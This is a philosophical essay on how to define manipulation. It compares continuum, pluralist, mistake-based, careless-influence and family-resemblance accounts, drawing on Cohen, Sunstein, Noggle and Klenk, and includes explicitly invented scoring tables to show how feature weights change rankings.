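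Another pair of examples is harder for the defender, because in both the person loses something by refusing. Cohen imagines that withdrawing encouragement from someone has about the same psychological effect as withdrawing welfare support. He thinks we are still much more likely to call the first manipulative and the second coercive, even if the person finds the loss of encouragement harder to bear. A defender could answer that the scale should measure what we can reasonably expect people to resist, rather than what they actually find hard. We expect adults to manage without encouragement but not without an income. This seems to me a fair description of how people use "coercion", but it changes the scale. A psychologist could no longer place an influence on the scale just by measuring its effect on the target, and would also need a view about what people should have to put up with.

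Cohen also doubts that manipulation ends and coercion begins at a single point. Some writers put that point where pressure becomes irresistible, and others where responsibility for the act shifts from the target to the influencer. A bank clerk who opens the safe for an armed robber might have been able to refuse, as a few very brave clerks have done, so the pressure on her was not strictly irresistible. She therefore counts as coerced only under the second test, because we hold the robber responsible for the loss of the money.

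We could accept both boundaries if they serve different purposes. Water can be hot enough for a bath without being hot enough for tea, and this is no objection to measuring temperature. Similarly, the pressure that makes consent invalid may be less than the pressure that fully excuses a crime. The drawback is that "Was it manipulation or coercion?" would have no answer until someone said why they wanted to know.

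The view also has problems at the persuasion end of the scale. A doctor who truthfully tells a patient that he will die within a month without an operation may leave him feeling that he has no choice, yet she has only given him a reason. Cohen rejects the claim that persuasion is never controlling. A defender of the view can plausibly reply that the pressure comes from the patient's illness and not from the doctor, but then the source of the pressure matters as well as the amount.

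Some influence is neither persuasion nor coercion but seems harmless, such as wearing a suit to an interview. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) accepts that the continuum helps to separate benign influence from clearly problematic influence, but argues that it provides no reliable criteria for manipulation. Depending on how we define the two ends, far too much influence may fall between them, and a requirement that AI systems avoid all of it would be needlessly strict.

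### Sunstein's definition by degree

Defining manipulation as a level of pressure between persuasion and coercion also doesn't explain how to tell which of two manipulative acts is more manipulative. Water is lukewarm when its temperature is between cold and hot, but heating lukewarm water does not make it more and more lukewarm. Similarly, if manipulation is moderate pressure, adding pressure to a guilt trip will eventually turn it into coercion, and it is unclear whether the most manipulative guilt trip is in the middle of the range or just below the top.

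Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, does compare them, suggesting that an effort to influence someone's choice is manipulative "to the extent that" it does not "sufficiently" engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation.

The phrase "to the extent that" makes manipulation scalar, and Sunstein says we should speak of degrees of manipulation rather than an on-off switch. Subliminal advertising is at one extreme because it is meant to bypass deliberation altogether. Framing a problem to provoke a certain response is milder because it is meant only to influence deliberation by triggering automatic reactions. Sunstein counts a vivid presentation about the advantages of a particular mortgage as a borderline case, and a sign warning drivers about deer as not manipulative at all.

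"Sufficiently" sets the point from which we measure. Without it, Sunstein thinks, the definition would cover far too much of everyday life, including a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice and a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by evoking the lives of same-sex couples. Neither relies only on deliberation, but we needn't conclude that either is manipulative. Sunstein does not use symbols, but we could write *s* for the amount of deliberation that would be sufficient on some occasion and *d* for the amount that the influence actually engages:

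manipulativeness = *s* − *d* if *d* is less than *s*, and 0 otherwise.

The definition therefore works rather like "overdue", with *s* in the part of the due date.

It is much harder to find out what *s* is. Cohen argues that we can't determine it by any standard fixed in advance, and that what counts as sufficient depends on prevailing norms. A few minutes' thought may be enough for choosing a sandwich but not for choosing a mortgage, and we expect different things from a friend who wants company than from a bank. Cohen concludes that the definition relies on a vast set of social practices that no definition could capture.

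Sunstein's own discussion complicates the role of norms. He says the standard is objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on whether the chooser believes she has deliberated enough. This is compatible with Cohen's point, since a social norm doesn't depend on one person's opinion either. But Sunstein also says that existing conventions permit car advertisements that show attractive couples and glamorous parties instead of information about the car, and he finds it plausible that these advertisements still don't engage deliberation sufficiently. If so, people can accept a practice that is still manipulative, and *s* must depend on something more than what people accept, though he doesn't say exactly what.

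Sunstein admits that his definition may not cover every kind of manipulation. Some judgements are properly automatic, such as an immediate attraction to a person or a food. If a friend uses unpleasant pictures to put you off someone you find attractive, the friend may well have manipulated you. But you had no need to deliberate, so *s* is about zero and this doesn't count as manipulation under his definition.

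Cohen quotes Sunstein as saying that manipulation lies on a continuum "for which coercion is the endpoint". But in *Manipulation* Sunstein describes coercion as usually transparent and blunt, with no trickery. Someone who hears "your money or your life" can understand the situation perfectly and sensibly decide to hand over the money. On a scale of insufficient deliberation, this robbery might score lower than the car advertisement. So we can hold that manipulation comes in degrees without holding that it shades into coercion.

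### Adding more dimensions

If pressure and failures of deliberation are different quantities, one scale may not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a version with two scales, one running from rational persuasion to coercion and the other from rational persuasion to outright lying. Manipulation is the area between them. This version can accommodate the answer about Nicky, which involves little pressure but is close to a lie.

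Sapir Handelman added a third axis in 2009, for how much control an influence exerts. Cohen's example of a grumpy man shows why someone might want one. A stranger asks the man for directions, and he knows the way but says "No clue!" because he can't face a conversation. Cohen thinks the man lies without manipulating anyone, since he has no interest in how the stranger's mind works or in what the stranger does next. His lie is as untruthful as Iago's, but it involves much less control.

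With several axes, we may be unable to rank influences from least to most manipulative. The table gives illustrative ratings for four of Irving's tactics, from 0 (none) to 3 (a lot). The last two columns show each tactic's total, with pressure counted twice in the first and untruth counted twice in the second.

| Tactic | Pressure | Untruth | Control | Total, pressure doubled | Total, untruth doubled |
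|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional blackmail | 3 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Nagging | 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Exaggeration | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Gaslighting | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Two comparisons hold whatever weights we give the axes. Emotional blackmail scores at least as high as nagging on every axis and higher on one, and so does gaslighting compared with exaggeration. The other four depend on the weights. If pressure counts double, emotional blackmail ranks first and exaggeration last, but if untruth counts double, gaslighting ranks first and exaggeration moves up to second. The model gives no basis for choosing the weights.

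I don't think this refutes the idea that manipulation comes in degrees. Health has several dimensions too, and we can still say that one person is healthier than another when the difference is clear enough, even if we can't rank a man with asthma against a man with a bad knee. But it does mean that we often can't measure how manipulative an act was with a single number without first deciding how much each dimension matters.

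Handelman says that manipulation looks like "a weird mixture of persuasion, coercion, and deception". Cohen's more basic objection is that this does not specify which mixtures count. It leaves open whether one ingredient can be missing, and whether adding more of one leaves less room for another. Putting the ingredients on separate axes answers these two questions, because an influence can score zero on one axis and any amount on the others. But it does not settle which region of the space is manipulation, or why we should give that region one name if pure pressure and pure trickery are different kinds of thing.

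### More manipulative, more effective and more wrong

A more manipulative influence is not necessarily more effective or morally worse. Subliminal advertising is as manipulative as anything on Sunstein's scale, but it probably works far less well than people imagine. A reminder that a bill is due may work very well without being manipulative.

Whether a failed attempt can be manipulative depends on the definition. Faden and Beauchamp defined psychological manipulation as an act that successfully influences someone, so on their definition an advertisement that nobody responds to is not manipulation. Sunstein defines manipulation as a kind of effort, which allows an attempt to be highly manipulative even if it achieves nothing.

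He also doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He takes "sufficiently" to concern how much someone deliberates, not whether the influence is justified. Police officers who bypass a would-be kidnapper's deliberation to stop him are manipulating him, but they may be right to do so. He thinks the ethical objection is stronger when the manipulator's aims are selfish or venal, and when the manipulation successfully bypasses the target's deliberation.

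In one of Sunstein's examples, public officials warn people that their chance of dying from heart disease will triple if they do not change some habit. Their risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is accurate, but "triple" frightens people more than the two figures would, and Sunstein counts it as mildly manipulative. Across a large population it might save lives, which might justify it. A swindler might get a widow to part with her savings by adding one flattering remark to a mostly accurate sales talk. He may manipulate her no more than the officials manipulate the public, but what he does is far worse. The police manipulate the kidnapper more than the officials or the swindler manipulate anyone, but they have the best excuse.

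This makes it hard to answer Mandava and Millum's question about Dr. Khan by specifying an amount of manipulation. The same gentle manipulation might be tolerable if he is recruiting people to fill in a questionnaire but unacceptable if they will be testing a dangerous drug.

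## The view that manipulation is two or more different things

A salesman who claims that a used car has had one owner, when it has had four, gets his customer to buy it by giving her a false belief. He would probably lose the sale if she learned the truth before signing. A man who sulks for a week until his wife cancels a holiday need not mislead her. She knows that he is sulking and why, and she cancels because another week of it would be miserable. Most people would call both men manipulative. We can rate each of them on Handelman's separate axes for trickery and pressure, but that doesn't explain why the same word applies to both.

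Pluralists think "manipulation", like "jade", refers to more than one kind of thing, so they expect any definition of it to be disjunctive, of the form "either A or B".

### Rudinow's definition

The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed a disjunctive definition of manipulation in 1978. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his initial wording was that one person attempts to manipulate another if and only if he tries to influence her behaviour by deception, by pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness.

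Rudinow then removed pressure from the list. In his view, pressure is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. For example, an employer who announces that late reports will cost people their bonus puts pressure on all his staff, but few of us would call him manipulative. It would be different if he sighed loudly whenever one employee went home on time, knowing that she dreaded disapproval. Because manipulative pressure is already a way of playing on a weakness, Rudinow's final definition mentions only deception and playing on a supposed weakness. Whether pressure is manipulative therefore depends on what the influencer aims it at, not on whether its strength falls between persuasion and coercion.

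The sulking husband has tried to manipulate his wife even if she enjoys the quiet, because the definition concerns attempts and the weakness only has to be a supposed one. The definition also covers some influence that involves neither deception nor pressure. Cohen describes a man who needs help from a woman very sensitive to flattery. He praises her at every opportunity, but only for things he sincerely admires. He tells no lies and makes none of her options worse, but he is still playing on a weakness.

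Both halves of Rudinow's definition may be too broad. Cohen's grumpy man deceives the stranger who asks for directions, but doesn't seem to manipulate him. The half about playing on a person's weakness doesn't distinguish between two cases from Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. She thinks it is manipulative to bake cookies before showing a house, so that the smell makes buyers keener to make an offer, but not manipulative for a bakery to put fresh cookies in an open window. Both play on people's weakness for the smell of cookies. The difference may be that the smell is a reason to buy cookies but not a reason to buy a house, and Rudinow's definition doesn't mention reasons.

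Later writers have also defined manipulation disjunctively. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Tomlinson (1986), Sher (2011), and Mandava and Millum (2013). Faden, Beauchamp and King listed three kinds of manipulation: manipulation of a person's options, manipulation of information, and psychological manipulation.

### Greenspan's hybrid view

Patricia Greenspan suggested in 2003 that manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception, and partly for this reason doesn't fit squarely in either. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls her view conjunctive because it requires elements of both pressure and deception, whereas Rudinow's requires only one item from his list.

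Many real cases mix the two. A teenager pressing a friend to smoke may exaggerate how much the others will despise him for refusing. But suppose the others really will despise him as much as the teenager says. The friend then has no false beliefs, yet the teenager still seems to be manipulating him.

Other cases involve misdirection without pressure. In one of Cohen's examples, you have to report a blunder to someone who is bound to suspect a colleague of yours, and you want him to be furious with that colleague. You tell him exactly what happened, but you name the real culprit only after a few sentences. By then he is already angry with your colleague, and learning the truth does not completely calm him down.

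Greenspan said only that cases of manipulation "seem" to belong partly to both categories, so she may have meant to describe typical cases. As a definition, though, her view leaves out the honest teenager and the careful reporter.

### What a pluralist gains and owes

A pluralist can count both the car salesman and the sulking husband as manipulators without finding anything they share. She also has a simple answer to a question Noggle raised in 1996. If deceptive manipulation is wrong because it is deceptive, what is wrong with the other sort? She can say that it is wrong for some other reason, or that it often isn't wrong. The car buyer can complain that the salesman misled her, and the wife that her husband made her suffer for a choice that was hers to make. These complaints need different remedies. A law that forced sellers to disclose a car's history would help the buyer, but telling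 the wife that her husband is sulking wouldn't help her.

The pluralist should explain why one word covers both kinds. With jade the explanation is easy, since jadeite and nephrite look much alike and people carve them into the same sorts of things, but sulking doesn't look like lying. According to Cohen, Noggle wrote that our use of one term for trickery and pressure "cries out for explanation". Noggle says in his Stanford Encyclopedia entry that we should accept two irreducibly different forms of manipulation only reluctantly, after a serious search for something they share.

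The shared name could have a historical explanation, however. Cohen reports that the first recorded English use of "manipulation" for the psychological control of people dates from 1828, a hundred years after its first recorded use in any sense. If speakers extended a word for handling objects to people, they may have applied it to any skilful handling, whether by tricks or by pressure. This would explain why tricks and pressure share a name even if they don't share a mechanism, but it wouldn't explain why we rarely call a skilful honest argument manipulative.

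A pluralist also needs a reason to end her list where she does. Skinner's students conditioned him to lecture from the hallway, which is hard to describe as either deception or pressure. In an example of Cohen's, Daphne wants Gabby to choose D and fears that she will choose A, although Gabby is indifferent between them. Daphne gives her reasonable arguments for B, then for C once she is used to B, and finally for D. Gabby never reasons badly and has no objection to ending up with D, but Cohen thinks that Daphne has manipulated her. We could add "or conditioning" and "or leading someone by stages" to the definition, but if we add an item for every new case, the definition will be a list of past verdicts that doesn't help us judge the next one.

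### Noggle's Mistake Account

Noggle has developed the main rival to pluralism over several works. In 1996 he explained sulking as a kind of trickery. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. She wants Lebanese food, but Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese. He hopes her sympathy will lead her to give his wishes more weight than they should have on her night to choose. If it works, her state of mind is faulty even though she has all the facts. But Gretel might weigh his wishes correctly and still give in because she is tired of the sulking.

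In *Pressure, Trickery, and a Unified Account of Manipulation* (2020), Noggle instead looked for a mistake in Gretel's choice. He developed this idea into the Mistake Account, which he defends at length in *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status* (2025). On this account, all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, as in his early definition, while pressure induces akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgement. Noggle had used akrasia in 1996 to explain why tempting someone can be manipulative, and he now extended it to nagging and emotional blackmail.

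Suppose Gretel's restaurant is better than Hansel's by an amount *h*, leaving his sulking aside, and his sulking makes choosing hers worse by an amount *c*. If *c* is less than *h*, she still has more reason to choose her own restaurant. If she sees this and gives in anyway, she acts akratically, and Hansel has manipulated her. If *c* is greater than *h*, giving in is sensible and she makes no mistake. Noggle treats incentives the same way as pressure. An offer good enough to make compliance the best option is not manipulative, while a smaller one is manipulative if it works only because the target overreacts to it.

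The theory accounts well for some cases that involve no concealment. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, borrows one from Moti Gorin. Two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he makes no secret of why. After a stressful event she starts drinking again and loses the promotion. He hasn't deceived her or exactly pressured her, but he has got her to act against her better judgement.

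### The camping trip

Pressure doesn't always work through akrasia, though. Cohen uses an example of Barnhill's against the Mistake Account. A couple are discussing a family camping trip that only one of them wants. That partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?", and they cheer. The reluctant parent correctly judges that going is better than disappointing them, and agrees to go. Barnhill's published version, unlike her draft, says that this judgement is correct, which makes it hard to find a mistake in the parent's decision.

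In the terms used for Gretel, the children's disappointment has made *c* greater than *h*. The reluctant parent fully understands what has happened, and Cohen thinks giving in is rational and even wise. It would be absurd to call this coercion. So some pressure, such as the keen partner's trick, seems neither to depend on a mistake nor to be severe enough to coerce.

Sulking can also fall into the gap between manipulation and coercion. Hansel manipulates Gretel if he sulks a little and she gives in against her better judgement. But if he sulks so unbearably that giving in becomes sensible, then according to the Mistake Account he doesn't manipulate her, although he has behaved worse and is still far from coercing her.

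Noggle could reply by drawing on a footnote to his 1996 paper. Discussing Rudinow, he suggested there that changing someone's circumstances is better described as "maneuvering" than as manipulation. He compared the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. On this view, the keen partner maneuvered the other parent into going. Cohen objects that people call such behaviour manipulation, and that the two ways of influencing people blend into each other. He also notes that Noggle has since counted some changes to a person's surroundings as manipulative, such as putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria.

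Noggle could draw a better line by using Barnhill's distinction between manipulating a person, which means getting a non-ideal response out of them, and manipulating a situation so that the ideal response is the one you want. A seller who fills a house with the smell of cookies changes only the surroundings but still manipulates a person, because buyers who respond to the smell are responding badly. The camping trip is a case of manipulating a situation. If Noggle is right that customers who pick the salad because of its position are choosing badly, he could group the cafeteria with the cookies and still leave out the camping trip. But Barnhill calls both kinds manipulation and admits that she has no unified account of them. If Noggle adopted her distinction, he would have unified trickery with one sort of pressure and left out the other, which is roughly what a pluralist would expect.

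Cohen's other counterexamples are less damaging. In one, you can't decide between your options, although one of them, x, is clearly the best for you and you always choose the best option in the end. A friend who is afraid that you will miss your chance prods you until you shout that you'll take x. Cohen sees no mistake here, since x was the right choice. Noggle could reply, borrowing an idea from Massimo Renzo, that manipulated people sometimes do what they have reason to do but for the wrong reason. You chose x to stop the prodding, not because it was best. This reply would not work for the camping trip, because not wanting to disappoint one's children is a good reason to go.

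Cohen also imagines two incentives of equal strength, one financial and one sexual, and observes that only the sexual one may seem manipulative. If so, the size of the target's overreaction can't be all that matters. Cohen has written a further response, *On Noggle's "Mistake Account"*, for a debate with Noggle that the Journal of Practical Ethics scheduled for September 2026.

### Klenk's account of careless influence

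Another way to unify manipulation is to look for what its forms have in common in the influencer rather than the target. Marcia Baron described manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in trying to influence others. The opposite vice is doing too little, such as failing to stop a drunken guest from driving home. Tricksters and sulkers may both have the vice of excess, but people who coerce others have it too, so it isn't enough to define manipulation.

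Klenk proposes a more specific definition of manipulation as careless influence. On his definition, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons there may be for doing so. He need not believe that she has no such reasons. He counts as disregarding this if he would have chosen the same method even if it had shown her no reasons.

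The car salesman and the sulking husband both meet these conditions. So does James, who gave his cousin good arguments for atheism, if he would happily have used bad ones that worked equally well. The account also gives a believable result for the camping trip, which depends on why the keen partner called out to the children. The partner acted manipulatively if the only aim was to win the argument, but made a reasonable contribution to the discussion if the aim was to let the other parent see how much the children wanted to go, and the partner would not have called out otherwise.

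The account has some awkward implications. Coercion may be a form of manipulation, distinguished by force and loss of agency. Very many sales will be manipulative, since sellers seldom aim to reveal a buyer's reasons, and so will much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts this because he doesn't treat "manipulation" as a negative term and suspects that careless influence is often permissible. But the original question was why we use one word for lying and sulking and usually a different one for armed robbery. Carelessness about reasons may be common to all three, and if so, it doesn't explain the difference.

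Klenk also says that he is defining manipulative action, not what it is to be manipulated. The salesman and the husband may be careless in the same way even if what happens to the buyer is quite different from what happens to the wife. A pluralist could accept all of Klenk's account of manipulators and still hold that there are two ways of being manipulated.

### What would show that the kinds are irreducible

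Trickery and pressure are both ways of getting what one wants from other people, but that feature is too broad to refute the pluralist. The common feature would have to cover the clear cases of both, exclude most of what nobody calls manipulation, and help to explain why we group the cases together. Noggle's appeal to mistakes leaves out some pressure, and Klenk's appeal to carelessness includes a great deal besides manipulation. If every proposal failed in one of these two ways, we would have some reason to think that the kinds can't be reduced to one, though a better proposal could always turn up.

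Cases that mix trickery and pressure test this view more directly. If the two are separate kinds, and manipulation is one or the other, then a mixture should be manipulative only when at least one of its parts would be manipulative alone. The teenager who exaggerates his friends' contempt fits this, because the pressure would have been enough without the exaggeration. But suppose a colleague slightly exaggerates how much trouble a favour would save him, and looks a little hurt when you hesitate. Each might be ordinary office behaviour alone, but together they might be manipulative. A definition of the form "trickery or pressure" can't count such a case as manipulation, however carefully we define the two terms. If there are many cases like it, we would do better to weigh the features of an influence together than to sort influences into kinds.

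## The view that cases of manipulation share only a family resemblance

Ludwig Wittgenstein used games to question the assumption that things with the same name must have something in common. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he observed that many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it neither wins nor loses. Chess takes skill, while ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. He found many overlapping similarities among games rather than one feature they all share. He compared these to the likenesses within a family, where some members may have the same build and others the same nose or walk, but no one trait has to appear in all of them.

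Suppose one influence combines deception with pressure, a second combines pressure with playing on a weakness, and a third combines playing on a weakness with deception. Any two of them share a feature, but no feature is common to all three. Philosophers call a concept whose cases are related in this way a family-resemblance concept or a cluster concept.

If manipulation is a family-resemblance concept, its features can combine in many ways, so it does not divide into the separate kinds that pluralists propose. The case of the colleague who slightly exaggerates his trouble and also looks a little hurt is then no longer puzzling.

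### Alston and Ackerman on combinations of features

A cluster concept can still have a definition. "Having at least two of these three features" covers all the influences just described, although no single feature is necessary or sufficient. A definition is impossible only if nobody can say which combinations of features are enough, which William Alston called combinatorial vagueness. "Religion" seems vague in this way. Belief in gods, ritual, a moral code and a community of worshippers all count towards being a religion, but it is hard to say which of them a movement could lack and still be one.

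Felicia Ackerman thought that "manipulation" is vague in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the features she had in mind include inhibiting rational deliberation, deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness and playing on non-rational impulses. None of these is necessary or sufficient by itself.

Cases that support her are easy to find. Some people seem to manipulate others without showing the features usually linked to manipulation. A nagging teenager is neither deceptive nor shrewd, James did not inhibit his cousin's deliberation when he argued for atheism, and the FBI interrogator did nothing unethical on balance. Other people show such features but don't seem to manipulate anyone. The grumpy man who denied knowing the way was deceptive, a good chess player is shrewd, and someone who smiles at a clerk plays on non-rational impulses.

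Because Ackerman's list includes unethicalness, moral judgement can affect whether an influence is manipulative without settling the matter. This would explain why Irving's guilt trip looks less manipulative when Tonya's plan is immoral. It would also explain why he still manipulates the terrorist if he plays on her vanity for a good cause, since enough other features are present to make up for the lack of unethicalness.

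However, her claim about single features doesn't establish combinatorial vagueness. A rule requiring at least three of the six features would make none of them necessary or sufficient, but it would still draw a fairly sharp line. To show that the concept is vague in Alston's sense, she also needs to show that no such rule classifies the cases correctly. Such a rule does seem unlikely to work, since most of the features come in degrees and a great deal of one may matter more than a little of three.

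### Paradigm cases

Other philosophers shared Ackerman's doubt that manipulation could be defined. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver called trying to define it a "fruitless endeavour" in 1992, and Marcia Baron wrote in 2003 that manipulation was "too varied". All three still made general claims about it. Kligman and Culver described a manipulator as someone who stops trying to convince a person in good faith and instead deliberately puts pressure on the parts of her motivation that he thinks he can influence. Baron offered an account of manipulativeness as a vice.

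Jongepier and Klenk take Baron's remark to suggest that manipulation has no core cases. They disagree, because they think Iago's treatment of Othello is a core case. They draw on Christian Coons and Michael Weber, who edited a 2014 collection on manipulation, for the idea that resemblance to paradigm cases might hold the concept together. A borderline case would then bear only a weak or unclear resemblance to the paradigms.

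Requiring resemblance to a paradigm differs from Wittgenstein's treatment of games, in which no game has to serve as the standard. Paradigms have the advantage of limiting how far the word "manipulation" can spread. Iago resembles a flattering swindler, who resembles a charming salesman, who resembles a host who makes his guests feel witty. If overlapping similarities were enough, we could call the host a manipulator too, but he probably doesn't qualify if he has to resemble Iago directly. However, people need to agree on the paradigms, and someone who learned the word from Iago may extend it differently from someone who learned it from a sulking husband.

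### Cohen's cases against tests of outcome and process

Cohen argues for a cluster theory by looking for counterexamples to two kinds of test for manipulation. An outcome test, such as Noggle's early definition, classifies influence by whether it leaves the target with worse beliefs, feelings or choices than she ought to have. A process test classifies influence by whether it works by improper means, such as bad reasons.

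Cohen argues against the outcome test with a case he calls Salami, after the technique of getting something one slice at a time. Daphne persuades Gabby to make a choice that Gabby had an even chance of making on her own. But Daphne planned the whole sequence for her own benefit, and Gabby never noticed.

In another case, a shrewd beggar has learned to judge when people are most open to his requests. He follows a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates. The father often gives to charity, but he prefers organizations and would not have stopped in the street a minute earlier. Now he is in no hurry and his hand is already in his pocket. His children are watching, and he would be embarrassed to eat luxury chocolates in front of a poor man. The father gives the beggar some money. Cohen thinks the beggar manipulated him, even though the father acted on his own values and had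 no faulty belief or emotion.

The beggar's case is less convincing than Daphne's. The chocolates may have made the father see more clearly than usual that the beggar needed the money more than he did. If so, we could say the beggar picked a good moment and manipulated nobody. Or a defender of the outcome test could say the father gave because he was embarrassed, and so did the right thing for the wrong reason.

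Cohen also describes cases in which the outcome is faulty but nobody manipulates anyone. In one, two people on a date realize they are not a match and pass the time explaining abstract ideas to each other. They argue carelessly, and both go home with some badly supported beliefs. This is weak evidence against Noggle, whose definition requires an attempt to induce the fault. The applicant who dresses up for an interview is a better counterexample, because he intends to create an impression that his clothes don't justify.

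Cohen argues against the process test by citing the medieval philosopher Maimonides. Maimonides wrote in *The Guide for the Perplexed* that a teacher may have to give an inaccurate account of a difficult theorem because his pupils need the theorem for an easier subject. He may even have to treat a question as settled one way in one place and the opposite way in another. Such a teacher deliberately gives bad reasons, but he does so to help his pupils understand, and Cohen would not normally call this manipulation.

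A process can also look faultless when the influence is manipulative. Cohen imagines someone who presents a valid formal proof, expecting his listener to fail to follow it, be unwilling to admit this even to himself, and end up confused. A defender of the process test could reply that the speaker relies on the listener's shame as well as the proof, so the shame is part of the process, and it isn't a reason to accept anything. This seems right, but it means we have to decide which parts of an exchange to examine before we can apply the test.

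Daphne passes both tests, just as an honest adviser would, because each of her arguments is reasonable and Gabby is content with the result. No combination of the two tests alone can therefore distinguish Daphne from the honest adviser. A definition that also included something else, such as Daphne's hidden plan, might still succeed.

### Knowing when a condition applies

Cohen also argues that even a definition with the right conditions would depend on our existing understanding of manipulation. He makes this argument against Moti Gorin's definition, under which influence can be manipulative in several ways, including giving someone bad reasons and giving her good reasons from an ulterior motive.

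In Cohen's example, David hopes to meet a friend of Dina's at a party, and the friend may come if Dina does. Dina asks David whether she should go. He truthfully tells her that going would be excellent for her career because of the people she would meet. Cohen sees no manipulation here, despite David's ulterior motive. In a second version, David gives Dina the same advice without being asked, knowing that she is interested in him and will probably think he means more by it than career advice. Cohen thinks David now manipulates her.

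The advice and the ulterior motive are the same in both versions. The versions differ in who started the conversation and what Dina hopes for, and nothing in Gorin's definition implies that these differences matter. Cohen concludes that we recognize the manipulation first and then choose the condition that fits. A critic could answer that we have merely found another condition to add, that David takes advantage of Dina's hopes. Cohen's argument works only if there is no end to such additions.

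Cohen gives some reason to think so. A person who says "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" may be reminding her partner of the consequences of his choice, putting pressure on him, or frightening him into obeying. In Cohen's view, her words could be rational persuasion, manipulation or coercion, depending on how serious each thinks the other is, how vulnerable they are and how they usually talk to each other. It would be hard to list every such factor that might matter.

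### Mechanification

Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that rational persuasion and other forms of influence are usually so mixed together that we cannot identify manipulation by separating them. For example, a doctor who explains the case for an operation also influences the patient through tone of voice and manner. Most such mixtures are unremarkable, but if some of their features gradually change, we reach a threshold where we begin to see the influence as manipulation. Because the features can interact in countless ways, Cohen holds that the concept consists in this perception rather than in a formula.

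Cohen thinks that in manipulation we see one person operating another like a machine. He calls this "mechanification" and regards it as a conceptual metaphor. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson popularized that term in 1980 for metaphors that shape how we think about a subject, as when we think of arguments as battles that people win and lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Cohen as saying that this metaphor is "constitutive of the concept of manipulation". Talk of pressing someone's buttons would then be more than a colourful description of manipulation, because we would not have the concept without the metaphor.

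The metaphor fits some of Cohen's earlier judgements well. The grumpy man's lie misleads the stranger because of what his words mean, whereas Iago has to know a great deal about how Othello's mind works. The metaphor also suggests how manipulation differs from coercion. Cohen says coercion suppresses a person's agency, while manipulation uses it to further the manipulator's plan. A thief can get chocolate from a vending machine by breaking it open or by finding out which buttons release it, and manipulation is more like using the buttons.

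How readily we see an influence in this way depends on its features. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists six of those that Cohen discusses:

- The influencer intends to influence the target in a mechanifying way.
- He gets into the target's head, as Iago does.
- He exploits a psychological vulnerability, such as a weakness for flattery.
- The influence is not transparent to the target.
- It has effects that the target does not want.
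- It departs from the influence we would expect in the situation.

The other four of Cohen's ten criteria are the intensity of the intention, bypassing or subverting rational control, acting for the influencer's own sake, and making the target a pawn in a larger plan. None of the ten is necessary, and the more of them an influence meets, the closer it is to a prototype of manipulation. Many of them also come in degrees, so influences range from clearly manipulative to clearly innocent, with no sharp boundary.

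Wearing a suit to an interview counts as innocent on this view largely because everyone expects it. Daphne's plan has few of the features that usually alarm people, since she gives Gabby reasonable arguments for something Gabby doesn't mind. But she hides the plan, carries it out for her own benefit, and uses Gabby as a pawn.

### Three messages with invented scores

Suppose we try to use such a list to measure manipulation in three invented cases. A man writes to his sister, who is grieving for their mother, that Mum would have been heartbroken to see her miss Christmas. A hotel's website says only one room is left at this price, without mentioning that the hotel has forty similar rooms for a pound more. A landlord texts his tenant that his little girl has drawn her a picture, then asks whether she has seen his letter about the rent increase.

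The scores below run from 0 (none) to 3 (a lot). They are made up, and Cohen does not propose adding scores this way.

| Feature | Brother | Hotel | Landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanifying intention | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Getting into the target's head | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Exploiting vulnerability | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-transparency | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Unwanted effects | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Departure from expectations | 1 | 1 | 3 |
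| **Total** | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Total, vulnerability doubled | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Total, non-transparency doubled | 11 | 14 | 11 |
| Total, departure doubled | 12 | 12 | 13 |

The brother and the hotel have the same total for very different reasons. The brother is using his sister's grief, although she knows exactly what he is doing. The hotel knows little about its customers but hides the facts from them. Someone who saw only the totals would not know whether to ask for more honesty or more kindness.

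The order also depends on the weights. The brother's message is the most manipulative if vulnerability counts double, and the hotel's is if non-transparency counts double. The landlord's message has the lowest unweighted total, but it moves to the top if departure from expectations counts double, because few tenants expect a child's drawing to come with a rent increase. Each message scores higher than each of the others on at least one feature, so changing the weights can reverse the order of any two.

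Adding the scores also assumes that each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are, which may be wrong. Exploiting a weakness might be much more manipulative when the target can't see it happening. We could represent this by multiplying the scores for vulnerability and non-transparency and adding the result to the total. The brother would stay at 11, the hotel would rise to 14 and the landlord to 11. If the features interact in countless ways, as Cohen believes, choosing better weights won't be enough. Researchers who score the output of AI systems against lists of features, none of them required, have to make similar choices about how to combine the scores.

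### Resemblance and the metaphor

Any two things resemble each other in some respect. An honest advertisement resembles Iago's lies because both use words to change what someone does. Defining manipulation as whatever resembles the paradigm cases therefore gives us very little information until we know which resemblances count and how much.

Cohen can answer that the machine metaphor shows which features are relevant. To operate a machine, you need to know its mechanism and reach its controls, but you don't need its understanding or agreement. This would explain why getting into someone's head matters while using words does not, and why concealment belongs on the list. The metaphor doesn't determine how much each feature counts, but people weigh features without a formula in other matters too. For example, we can see that a face is friendly without being able to say how much the eyes count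 compared with the mouth.

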